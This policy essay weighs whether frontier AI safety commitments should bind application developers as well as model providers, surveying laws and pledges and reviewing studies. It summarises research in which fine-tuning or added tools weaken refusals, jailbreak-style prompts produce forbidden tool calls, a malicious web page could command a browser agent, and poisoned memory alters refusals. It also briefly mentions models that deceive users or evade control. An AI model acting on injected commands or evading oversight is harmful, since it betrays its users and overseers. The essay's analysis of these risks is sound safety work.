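# Extending frontier AI safety commitments from model providers to application developers

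## The AI value chain and whom safety commitments bind today

A frontier safety commitment is a promise or legal duty to assess severe risks from the most capable AI models, set limits on those risks, and act when a model reaches those limits. The risks include help with building biological weapons, large cyberattacks, and models that escape human control. Nearly all of these commitments apply to the few companies that train the models. But most people use the models through products that other firms build on them, and those firms have rarely made similar commitments.

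In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) found that regulators and researchers had so far concentrated on the companies that train AI models rather than the firms that build on them. They thought this was a sensible place to start, since the companies that train models have the resources to manage risks, but warned that it could leave "a major gap" in regulation. The size of that gap depends on who the other firms are and what each of them controls.

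### The firms in the chain

The AI value chain is the sequence of firms that contribute to an AI product. It runs from computing power and data, through the model, to the finished application and its users. Williams and colleagues list seven kinds of actor, adapting a scheme from the nonprofit Partnership on AI.

The AI value chain starts with compute and cloud providers. Nvidia makes chips, and Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure rent out the machines that others use to train and run models. Data providers such as Common Crawl and Scale AI supply training data. A model provider uses this computing power and data to train a foundation model, which learns from broad data and can be adapted by others to many tasks. EU law calls this a general-purpose AI model. The table lists OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini) and Meta (Llama) as examples of model providers.

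A firm that wants to build on one of these models can get it directly from the provider or through a host, which is a cloud service or model hub such as Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Azure or Hugging Face. The firm that builds a product with the model is the application developer. Williams and colleagues use a narrower term, "downstream developer", for anyone who modifies another actor's foundation model. For them, modification includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller dataset, and scaffolding, which is a program around the model that can, for instance, run it as an agent that takes many steps by itself. Their definition excludes a firm that puts an unchanged model into a product. "Application developer" includes that firm because it has still chosen the customers, the task and the data.

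Distribution platforms, such as Apple's App Store, carry the finished applications. Williams and colleagues place users at the end of the chain, with examples ranging from finance companies to medical patients. A finance company that uses an AI product in its own work is a deployer, and it picks the product and can write conditions into the contract. A patient whose doctor uses such a product usually can't choose it or set conditions on its use.

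One company often holds several of these roles. OpenAI trains GPT models and also runs a store where others offer applications based on them. Google rents out computing power and trains Gemini. Amazon and Microsoft each appear in the table twice, as suppliers of computing power and as hosts, and both have also signed safety commitments for their own frontier models. To know what Microsoft's commitments cover, one has to ask whether it signed only as a maker of models or also as a host of other companies' models.

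A few companies train frontier models, while Williams and colleagues put the number of downstream developers in the thousands. They also reported that Hugging Face alone hosted over 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of earlier ones. Microsoft's service for building on OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 customer organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year. These counts are old and certainly too low now, but they show why a regulator would rather deal with the providers.

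### Two examples

Suppose a firm of a dozen people sells employers a tool for screening job applicants. It rents a foundation model through a cloud host and fine-tunes it on several thousand old applications and recruiters' decisions on them. The employer, which is the deployer, uploads new applications and gets back a ranking. The firm's contract is with the host, so the model provider may never have heard of the firm. The obvious danger is that the tool rejects good applicants for bad reasons, not that it helps someone build a weapon.

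Suppose next that a security company builds an agent to look for weaknesses in its customers' networks. It gets a frontier model directly from the provider and doesn't change the model's parameters. It adds a program that lets the model run scanning tools, read the results and attempt break-ins for hours without a person approving each step. The customer who orders the test is the deployer. The customer is paying for the agent's ability to break into networks, which is also one of the severe risks that frontier commitments address. If the agent mistakenly goes beyond the customer's network, the test becomes a real attack on somebody else.

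Of the two firms, only the hiring firm has changed the model itself. A rule that covers firms according to how deeply they alter the model would therefore apply to it first, even though the security company's product poses a much greater risk of catastrophe.

### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the broadest set of company promises, the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Sixteen organisations had agreed to them. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, Zhipu.ai of China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates.

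Each signatory agreed to assess the risks of its frontier models and systems throughout their life cycle, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It would set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced, and check how close a model was to crossing them. It would explain in advance how it planned to keep risks below the thresholds, for example by changing how the model behaves or guarding its parameters against theft, and what it would do if a model reached one. It also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold.

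The remaining commitments support these. Signatories agreed to assign staff and resources to the work, be open about how they carried it out, and explain what part outsiders such as governments and academics play in checking it. All sixteen were to publish a safety framework, a document setting out their approach to severe risks, by the next summit in France. They reserved the right to change their approach if they publicly explained why.

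None of this places a duty on firms further down the chain. Application developers are covered only indirectly, as part of what providers have to consider. Providers' risk assessments should consider the context in which a model will operate and its "foreseeable use and misuse", and providers should report publicly which uses are appropriate and which are not. The provider whose model drives the security agent should therefore have considered that customers would build such agents, but the company that built this one has made no commitments.

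The commitments cover frontier "models or systems", and a security agent running on a frontier model might well count as a frontier system. Its maker is still not bound, because it did not sign the commitments. The commitments are harder to apply to companies that host other companies' models. Signatories promised to develop and deploy "their" frontier models and systems responsibly. When Amazon offers another company's model to its cloud customers, it is in some sense deploying it, but it is unclear whether the model counts as Amazon's.

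### Laws and pledges since Seoul

The European Union tied similar promises to a statute. Its AI Act places legal duties on companies that provide general-purpose models "with systemic risk", the EU's category for the most capable ones. The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (final version 10 July 2025) gives those companies a way to show they comply. Signing is voluntary, and following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance.

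The Code's safety chapter contains ten commitments. Signatories adopt a framework, identify and analyse systemic risks, and use stated criteria to decide whether the risks are acceptable before going ahead. They put safety and security measures in place, send the AI Office (the European Commission's supervisor for these models) a report on each model before it goes on the market, assign responsibility inside the company, report serious incidents and keep records. After release, when the model is already in other firms' products, signatories must still monitor it, and they must track serious incidents throughout its life. Application developers appear in the Code mainly as recipients of the model documentation that providers must give them. However, a firm that modifies a model can become the provider of the modified version under EU rules.

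US states have moved first. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as having enacted frontier AI laws. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they manage risk, including from models they use only internally. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that the fines, up to $1 million per violation, apply to breaches of the company's own framework, and that what counts as a breach is still legally unclear. A company that commits to little in its framework therefore has few commitments it can be fined for breaking. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), and the Illinois law, SB 315, follows in 2027.

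New York's RAISE Act, as amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) describes its scope. The Act defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers of these models must publish a transparency report on each one and report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also register with the state and publish a safety framework. The Act defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys property worth over $1 billion. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear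 weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

New York is nearly ready to enforce the Act. It opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and a week later the state's attorney general announced a dedicated AI unit, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported. According to Chip Dispatch, a first violation can cost a company up to $1 million and later ones up to $3 million. The hiring firm has no chance of meeting either of the Act's numerical tests. The security company might one day earn $500 million, but it would still not have trained a frontier model.

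There is no comparable federal statute. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The document is under 400 words long, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). The companies agreed to adopt "robust internal controls", have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls work, and set up a board committee to read the auditors' reports, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Some of the companies were already doing parts of this. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no mechanism for enforcing it.

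The accord had no timetable until the White House published one on 3 December 2026. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance (quoted in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. At least one signatory started early. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun to receive access similar to that of employees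 and would publish its risk assessments.

Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the other executives agreed to the accord, but neither company signed it, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Both companies are large hosts and had signed at Seoul.

The table shows the status of the five instruments in early December 2026 and how each treats the makers of the hiring tool and the security agent.

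| Instrument | Whom it binds | Force and current state | The two application developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | The sixteen original signatories, for their own frontier models and systems | Voluntary | Not bound, since neither signed |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter, July 2025 | Signatories that provide general-purpose models with systemic risk | Voluntary way to show compliance with binding duties in the AI Act | Not bound, unless changes to a model make the firm the provider of such a model |
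| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Law, in force since January 2026; fines up to $1 million per violation | Not bound |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; further duties above $500 million in revenue | Law, in force from 1 January 2027; fines up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Not bound |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX | Voluntary; deadlines on 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | Not bound |

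### How well companies keep their promises

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation SaferAI, graded the safety frameworks that twelve companies had published by December 2025. They scored each company on 65 weighted criteria, which they drew from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

The scores were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on each criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores do not simply reflect an impossible standard. The gap was widest in governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. The best practices there would have scored 75% combined, while the median company scored 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and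 thresholds often relied on unmeasurable terms like "severe". Most frameworks used phrases like "may consider" for important steps such as pausing development.

These grades assess documents, and a company can behave better or worse than its framework. Stelling and colleagues did not try to measure conduct. All sixteen Seoul signatories had promised to publish a framework by the French summit. If, as Stelling and colleagues counted, only twelve companies had done so by the end of 2025, at least four signatories had broken the easiest of their commitments.

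The AI Safety Index of July 2026 supports the same conclusion. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on catastrophic AI risk, had seven outside reviewers grade nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic received a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers worked largely from public material, and four of the nine companies, including all three that failed, did not answer the institute's survey. Some of the low grades may therefore reflect a lack of disclosure as much as conduct. The institute also has a well-known position on AI risk, and several of the reviewers share its concerns.

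The reviewers also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each weakened or removed earlier commitments to pause development if a model reached a danger threshold. This finding depends less on the reviewers' outlook than their grades do. Pausing is the hardest promise in the Seoul text, which all four companies had signed (Google for DeepMind). The Seoul commitments allow companies to revise their approach if they give public reasons, but Stelling and colleagues had already found framework revisions that weakened a commitment without clear justification.

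Mistral's models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their parameters, change them and run them without Mistral's involvement. In response to its failing grade, the company told Axios that its business customers therefore decide how to fine-tune and deploy the models, and can build in the safety controls that their own setting requires. If Mistral is right, much of the safety work on its models falls to application developers, but none of the five instruments gives them safety duties of their own.

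### Four meanings of "extending" a commitment

Extending frontier commitments to application developers can mean different things. Under the simplest proposal, each application developer would do what model providers now do: assess severe risks, set thresholds and refrain from release above them. This would make almost no sense for the hiring firm, where a dozen people would have to write a framework on biological weapons for a program that sorts job applications. It makes more sense for the security company, but the company may be unable to do the work because it reaches the model only through the provider's interface and knows little about how the provider trained it. Williams and colleagues suggest applying direct regulation only to developers likely to raise risk to an unacceptable level. The duties might include testing a modified model for new dangerous capabilities and reporting incidents.

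Derived duties are lighter because the application developer promises only to keep the provider's safety assessment valid, not to repeat it. If the provider judged its model safe for security work on the assumption that a person approves every attempted break-in, the security company would undertake to keep that person in place and to tell the provider if an attack went astray. The hiring firm would undertake to check that fine-tuning had not removed the model's refusals of dangerous requests. Providers could impose such duties by contract, through the usage policies that list what customers may not do. This would cost little, and each firm would be responsible only for things it controls. However, a derived duty is only as good as the assessment it is based on, and if the provider never wrote down what that assessment assumed, the customer cannot know exactly what to preserve.

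Regulators could instead leave application developers alone and hold providers responsible for what their customers do with the models. Williams and colleagues call this regulating upstream. The law would require providers to build in safeguards that survive modification and to limit which modifications customers can make. They expect some regulation of this kind to be necessary but not sufficient, because no provider can foresee every modification, and a provider held responsible for all of them may forbid harmless ones. How much a provider can do also depends on how customers get the model. The security company's provider can monitor how the company uses the model and cut off access, while the hiring firm's provider may have to rely on the host. A provider of open-weight models has almost no control over customers after release, so this proposal is hard to reconcile with Mistral's view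 of who should control safety.

Finally, application developers could pledge to use only models whose providers have made safety commitments. This sourcing pledge would require no expertise in biology or cyberattacks. The hiring firm could comply in an afternoon by looking up who made the model that its host rents out. If enough firms did the same, a provider without commitments would lose business.

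It is hard to decide which commitments a sourcing pledge should count. A Seoul signature would be the easiest test, but Mistral and xAI both signed at Seoul and both failed the July 2026 index. Requiring a signature on the White House accord would admit xAI through SpaceX and exclude Microsoft, Amazon and every provider outside the United States. A published framework is a better test because a buyer can at least read it, though Cohere's would pass despite scoring 8%. To have any force, a sourcing pledge would have to name a minimum standard and someone to judge whether providers meet it, since a firm of a dozen people could not judge that itself.

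## Does binding only the model providers leave a gap?

Every proposal to extend frontier commitments assumes that duties on model providers leave some risk that nobody has to manage. The argument for such a gap has four premises:

1. Providers design and test their safety measures on the model as they release it.
2. Later changes can add abilities to the model or weaken its safeguards.
3. The provider can neither foresee most of these changes nor see them once they happen.
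4. No other rule catches the risk that results.

If all four premises are true, a provider can keep every commitment and its model can still become dangerous inside someone else's product, with nobody obliged to check. Each premise could be true for one kind of harm, ordinary or severe, and false for the other. Ordinary harm includes a hiring tool rejecting good applicants, a medical chatbot giving dangerous advice, and an agent leaking customers' records. Severe harm means the catastrophes that frontier commitments cover.

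### What providers test

Gringras (2026) observes in *Safety Under Scaffolding* that the vast majority of published safety benchmark results come from putting questions to a bare model and scoring its answers. This holds for research papers, outside evaluations and model cards, the documents that providers publish alongside a model. Such results describe one version of a model in one setting. The "safety card" template in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) states that the reported properties apply only to the specific release, and that anyone who fine-tunes or redistributes the model must update or replace the card with new evaluations.

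Some providers do test more than the model alone. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documented 30 widely used agents and found that four of them (ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use) had a safety report on the agent itself, meaning the model together with its tools. OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT Agent covered severe risks, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and autonomy.

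Model providers built all four of these agents and tested them with tools and approval steps they chose. ChatGPT Agent prompts the user for approval before sensitive operations such as a purchase. The security company's agent attempts break-ins for hours with nobody approving each step. The security company's customers would therefore learn very little about its agent from OpenAI's report, even if both products ran on the same model.

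### What well-meant fine-tuning does to safeguards

Fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) trained five models to be better agents, using only harmless demonstrations of web browsing or coding. They trained three small open-weight models for both web browsing and coding, and two commercial models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, for coding only. Before and after training, they measured how often each model completed harmless and harmful tasks, and how often it refused the harmful ones.

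| Model and kind of work | Harmless tasks completed, before → after | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, web | 2% → 22% | 24% → 62% | 32% → 8% |
| GLM-4-9B, web | 5% → 17% | 27% → 54% | 3% → 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web | 3% → 7% | 14% → 57% | 3% → 13% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 72% → 72% | 43% → 66% | 15% → 3% |
| GLM-4-9B, code | 23% → 73% | 63% → 72% | 14% → 1% |
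| Qwen2.5-7B, code | 70% → 85% | 58% → 86% | 6% → 3% |
| GPT-4o-mini, code | 41% → 70% | 30% → 42% | 40% → 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 51% → 84% | 50% → 78% | 20% → 3% |

Every model completed more harmful tasks after fine-tuning, but for different reasons. Llama became no better at the harmless coding tasks but refused far fewer harmful ones, so its increase seems to come from weaker safeguards. Qwen refused more harmful web tasks after fine-tuning yet completed four times as many, probably because it had lacked the skill to do them before. Several models also completed many harmful tasks before fine-tuning. GLM completed 63% of the harmful coding tasks at that stage, so its provider's safeguards already had little effect on this kind of work.

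An application developer who looks for the damage can repair much of it. Hahm and colleagues wrote a program that searches for short phrases that make the agent more likely to refuse harmful requests when placed at the start of its replies. The phrases raised refusal rates by an average of 68% in web browsing and 45% in coding, and lowered performance on ordinary tasks by about 2%.

The results of medical fine-tuning vary more. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) reports tests of Llama-3.1-8B and two medical versions of it on ten categories of high-risk medical question. The original gave unsafe responses 1.6% of the time, compared with 61.2% for one medical version, UltraMedical, and 4.8% for the other. But in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), which tested models as controllers for a care robot, only UltraMedical consistently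 became safer, while three other medical families (Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe) became less safe. A provider or regulator can therefore infer almost nothing about a model's safety from the fact that a firm fine-tuned it on medical data, so someone has to test the model for the firm's intended use.

A firm may also have no reason to suspect a problem. *SPQR* (2025) describes a "silent" loss of safety in generative models, in which harmful behaviour returned after harmless fine-tuning while output quality stayed the same or improved. A developer who checked only quality would have called the fine-tuning a success. The makers of the hiring tool could easily make this mistake, since they presumably check whether its rankings match those of experienced recruiters.

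### What happens when a model can act

Giving a model tools can weaken its safeguards, even without further training. An agent acts by producing tool calls, which are structured requests (such as "retrieve this patient's record") that the surrounding program carries out. Providers have mostly trained models to refuse in words, and a model that does so may still make the call.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured how often models make unsafe tool calls in response to harmful requests they refuse in chat. They wrote 2,304 prompts set in finance, healthcare, education and law, and gave each harmful request to five open-weight models, first in plain chat and then with tools available. They used twenty fixed rules to judge whether a tool call was unsafe, for example because it lacked a required authorisation. Among the harmful requests a model refused in chat,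 the share that led to an unsafe call when it had tools ranged from 10% for Cohere's Command R to 52% for Qwen3-14B.

Command R's low figure is less reassuring than it looks, because the model made a tool call for only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. Some of the difference between the tool and chat versions may come from the wording of the prompts, since only the tool prompts named specific tools.

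Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six commercial and open-weight models that were near the frontier in February 2026, mostly with prompts designed to get around safeguards. They varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that an application developer writes. With neutral instructions, GPT-5.2 avoided all forbidden tool calls in 31% of runs. Instructions to check that each action was authorised raised this to 73%, and instructions to use its tools proactively lowered it to 16%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better throughout (80%, 95% and 74%), largely because it often made no tool calls. Changing a paragraph written by the application developer thus moved the results by 57 points for GPT-5.2, the most affected model, and 21 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the least affected.

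How often the models avoided forbidden calls also depended on the kind of work. Under neutral instructions, the six models avoided them in 56% of runs on average when working with employment records, but in only 21% when managing computer infrastructure, where the forbidden actions included reading passwords and access keys. The security company's agent would work in a similar environment. Cartagena and Teixeira also tried a program that blocks forbidden calls. The models attempted such calls about as often as before, but less private data ended up in their replies. An application developer can install a program like this, but the provider usually can't do it for them because it doesn't know which calls a particular business should forbid.

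Other estimates of the effect differ widely. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that violations rose from zero in text-only use to as much as 85% with tools. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026), which covers models that handle images as well as text, reports that failures to refuse rose by an average of only 5.7 percentage points, though they rose for every model on every set of tests. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest failure rate without tools, 13.6%, which rose to 18.1% with them.

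Gringras provides the main evidence against such a gap. He registered his plan in advance, then ran 60,112 scored tests of six leading models, comparing direct use with three kinds of scaffold. Two scaffolds, one that alternates reasoning with actions and one that uses several cooperating agents, lowered safety scores by an average of 0.8 points, which he had decided beforehand to count as no real difference. The third, which splits a question into pieces for separate workers and then merges their answers, lowered scores by 7.3 points. Much of that drop may be an artefact of question format, because the splitting removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions, and changing the format alone moved scores by 5 to 20 points.

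These results are largely compatible with those of the experiments with tools, which measured harmful actions. Gringras measured bias, truthfulness, flattery and needless refusal, all of which show up in a model's answers. Rearranging how a model works through a question may have little effect on average, and letting it act may have more. The averages also hide large differences. On one set of questions about flattery, the question-splitting scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test, and normally only the application developer knows the configuration.

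A product can also change while its model, tools and instructions stay the same. Many agents keep notes from one session to the next. *Context Scaling* (2026) warns that false or malicious material in these notes can spread errors across sessions and change what the agent refuses to do, after the model has passed its safety tests. An agent that carries notes from one customer's network to the next could fail in this way.

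### How much ability later changes add

The best-known estimate of gains in ability comes from a 2023 study by Davidson and colleagues, which examined ways to improve a finished model and asked how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement. According to Williams and colleagues, most of the techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and many to more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of what the original training cost.

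Those multiples describe the models of 2023. More recent experiments measure success on particular tasks, so their results can't be used to update the figures, but they leave little doubt that large gains are still possible. In the experiment by Hahm and colleagues, fine-tuning made Gemini 2.0 Flash much better at coding, though Llama gained nothing on the same tasks.

Scaffolds can add abilities that are hard to obtain otherwise. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) describes attempts to train bare models to imitate a model working inside a scaffold. Models of the same size never matched the system they imitated, although larger models, longer written reasoning and simpler scaffolds narrowed or closed the gap. A provider that tests only its bare model may therefore miss abilities that a customer's scaffold will bring out.

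A model's capabilities also depend on how much computing power it uses while running. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that since OpenAI's o1 appeared in 2024, giving a model longer to reason has reliably improved its performance on many tasks. They also doubt that hundreds of small models working in parallel are less dangerous than one large model simply because each took less computing power to train. New York's RAISE Act defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it and doesn't account for the computing power used to run it.

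### Harms on record

Laboratory results do not show that modified models are hurting people, and Williams and colleagues found verified cases "surprisingly scarce" in 2025. They suggested that it is hard to prove a modification caused a harm, and that journalists who report the misuse of an AI product seldom ask whether someone had modified the model. Their nearest example was image generators that people had adapted to make more realistic deepfakes, but they could not tell whether the deepfakes in the news had come from adapted models.

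Both explanations are plausible, but so is the simpler one that such harm was rare. The agent index doesn't settle the matter. Staufer and colleagues found known security incidents or reported concerns for 8 of their 30 agents by the end of 2025, but several of the eight were model providers' own products. In the case they describe most fully, Perplexity's Comet browser, security researchers had found weaknesses that would let a malicious web page give the agent commands. Those weaknesses don't show that any users were harmed.

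The scarcity of cases is evidence against urgent new rules for ordinary harm, which ought to be common enough to notice. It is much weaker evidence against such rules for severe harm, because a yearly risk that is small but still far too high would probably not produce a catastrophe within a few years.

### What the provider can foresee and see

A provider can't predict what thousands of customers will do with its model. *Regulating AI, Hypothetically and in Reality* (Howell, 2024), an opinion piece against regulation, compares requiring such predictions to holding a carmaker responsible for failing to foresee that a suicide bomber would use one of its cars. Howell calls it futile to hold developers to account for every later use. But if providers can't control later uses, that is also a reason to give some duties to the firms that can control them.

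Whether a provider can see customers' changes to its model depends on how they obtain it. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, note that a firm can fine-tune a model without knowing how its provider built it, and that the provider need not know about the fine-tuning or its purpose. This is the normal situation for open-weight models. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) reports a count of about 2,700 models on Hugging Face labelled as derived from four small open-weight models. The count excludes modified versions that firms keep private.

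A provider that runs the model on its own machines can monitor incoming requests, but it sees only part of the product. The software company HubSpot lets its customers build agents by filling in templates, and those agents run on OpenAI's models. The customer decides which databases the agent may use and whether a person must approve its actions. Staufer and colleagues point out that HubSpot can't anticipate every setting in which its customers will use these agents, and that the customers can't inspect the model. OpenAI is one step further from the customer than HubSpot.

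Application developers can see their own changes better than model providers can, though not the underlying model. *SafeTune* (2026), which presents software for finding and repairing safety damage after fine-tuning, calls the developer who did the fine-tuning "the party best positioned" to do this work. The agent index suggests that few application developers do it, or at least that few report it publicly. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information on each of the 30 agents and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. Agents for business use had the highest share of missing entries, at 66%. They found no internal safety test results for 25 agents and no information about outside testing for 23.

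None of the agents in the index that firms built on another company's model had its own safety report. Many of these firms instead publish data security certificates, which are useful but don't serve the same purpose as a safety report. Staufer and colleagues warn that regulators and buyers who see only documents about the underlying model may get "false assurance".

The index covers only public information up to 31 December 2025, so a company with a blank entry may have run a test and never published it. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, and only four companies made substantive comments. The index also leaves out agents built for a single field, so it would exclude both the hiring tool and the security agent.

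Apart from Chinese developers and the frontier companies themselves, nearly all the agents' makers relied mainly on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. This favours binding only the providers, because better safeguards at three companies would reach most of the market and evaluators could concentrate on a handful of models. The same dependence means that a fault in one family of models could affect many products at once.

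### How components interact

In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) argue that safety testing would miss some effects even if the provider tested its model and the application developer tested the finished product. An AI product contains many components, such as instructions, filters, databases and outside services, and different firms control them. Each component changes what the next one receives, and Neumann and Singh call the accumulated effect a cascade.

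One example is a mental health chatbot that a company provides for its employees. An employee who is having a bad day writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies all this as a mental health crisis. That triggers a crisis plan, a language model writes a therapeutic reply that follows the plan, and the company ends up with a formal report about the employee.

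A test of the language model alone would probably find nothing wrong, because the model gave a sensible reply to its input. A test of the whole chatbot might catch the overreaction if the tester tried a similar message, but it would not show which component caused it. Agents are harder to test because they may choose their tools and services as they run, so testers never see some of the combinations that later occur.

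Neumann and Singh offer an illustration and a review of existing audits, but did not measure how often cascades do harm. Their case is strongest when the aim is to find out why something went wrong. If a regulator only wants to know whether a product is safe enough to sell, testing the whole product thoroughly under realistic conditions would catch many cascades without explaining them. The model provider can't run that test alone because it doesn't have the product.

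### Whether other law already applies

Many laws already apply to application developers. Wang and colleagues note that regulators had applied rules on employment, credit, housing and public benefits to AI systems for years before ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues mention that in the EU, data protection law governs the personal data that firms use for fine-tuning, and the Cyber Resilience Act sets security standards for products with digital elements. Identity fraud and the distribution of child sexual abuse material are illegal whatever tools the offender uses.

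These laws cover much of what could go wrong with the hiring tool. If it discriminates, employment law applies whether the fault lay in the original model or in the fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues think rules should generally apply to how a model is used, as employment law does here. The same model can screen tenants or write children's stories, so rules aimed at the model itself tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". Sector law still leaves gaps, however. For example, employment law would not cover fine-tuning that also removed the model's refusals of dangerous requests. How much that matters depends on whether users can type their own questions or can only upload applications and receive a ranking.

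Existing law fits the security agent less well. The Cyber Resilience Act mainly covers whether a product can withstand attacks, but this agent is built to carry them out. The AI Office has indicated that it expects very few firms that modify a model to become subject to the EU's duties for model providers, and the security company hasn't changed the model's parameters. If its agent broke into the wrong network, other laws might punish someone or compensate the victim, but none of the laws mentioned here clearly requires the company to assess beforehand how much damage its agent could do.

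### The case for regulating only the largest developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that frontier AI may need preventive regulation but would apply it only to the largest developers. As an example, they suggest covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year researching and developing advanced general-purpose AI. They estimate that five to ten American firms produce frontier systems.

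They argue that some of the worst risks, such as a model that deceives its users, arise during training, and that a customer is unlikely to be able to detect or fix them. Other risks don't come from any particular product. For example, a developer might fail to protect a dangerous algorithm from theft, or an employee might sabotage the developer's internal safety systems. Regulators also have few people who understand the technology, and spreading them over thousands of small firms would waste their expertise. The argument is persuasive for the hiring firm, which can't retrain the model and wouldn't know how to look for deception.

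But Ball and Ramakrishnan also say that the abilities and risks of powerful systems increasingly come from scaffolding and from the computing power used to run them. They say safety often depends more on the systems and processes around a model than on the model itself. Application developers build many of those systems. To confine regulation to the largest companies, Ball and Ramakrishnan must therefore also assume that frontier companies, or firms acting for them, will build and control most of the widely used systems for the foreseeable future.

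The agent index makes that assumption doubtful. Many of its 30 agents come from firms such as HubSpot that build on other companies' models. However, the selection favoured large and well-known firms, so the index does not show that small ones matter much. The number of users is also a poor guide to severe risk. A specialist security agent with fifty customers could do more damage than an office assistant with fifty million users, because its customers pay for its ability to break into computer systems.

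### Ordinary harm and severe harm

For ordinary harm, the first three premises hold reasonably well. Providers mostly test bare models, harmless fine-tuning and added tools can greatly weaken safeguards, and providers often can't see the finished product. The claim that no other rule applies fails, at least in hiring, credit, housing and other fields with their own laws. The remaining gap is mostly in general-purpose office and browser agents, which may handle sensitive records without belonging to any one regulated field.

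The evidence for these premises is different when the harm is severe. Providers do test for catastrophic risks, in some cases with tools attached, so the claim that they examine only the bare model is partly false. There is good evidence that later changes make models more capable. The evidence that such changes weaken safeguards comes mostly from small or older models and from lesser harms, such as leaked records and bad medical advice, so any claim that safeguards against weapons of mass destruction fail as easily is an inference. Providers can see almost none of the changes made to open-weight models, but they can monitor much of what customers do with models they host. The claim that no other rule applies is strongest for severe harm, since little existing law requires application developers to look for severe risks before release. The gap is serious for the few firms whose products add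 dangerous abilities or the freedom to use them, which include the security company but almost certainly not the hiring firm.

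## How a safety rule on one firm changes what the others do

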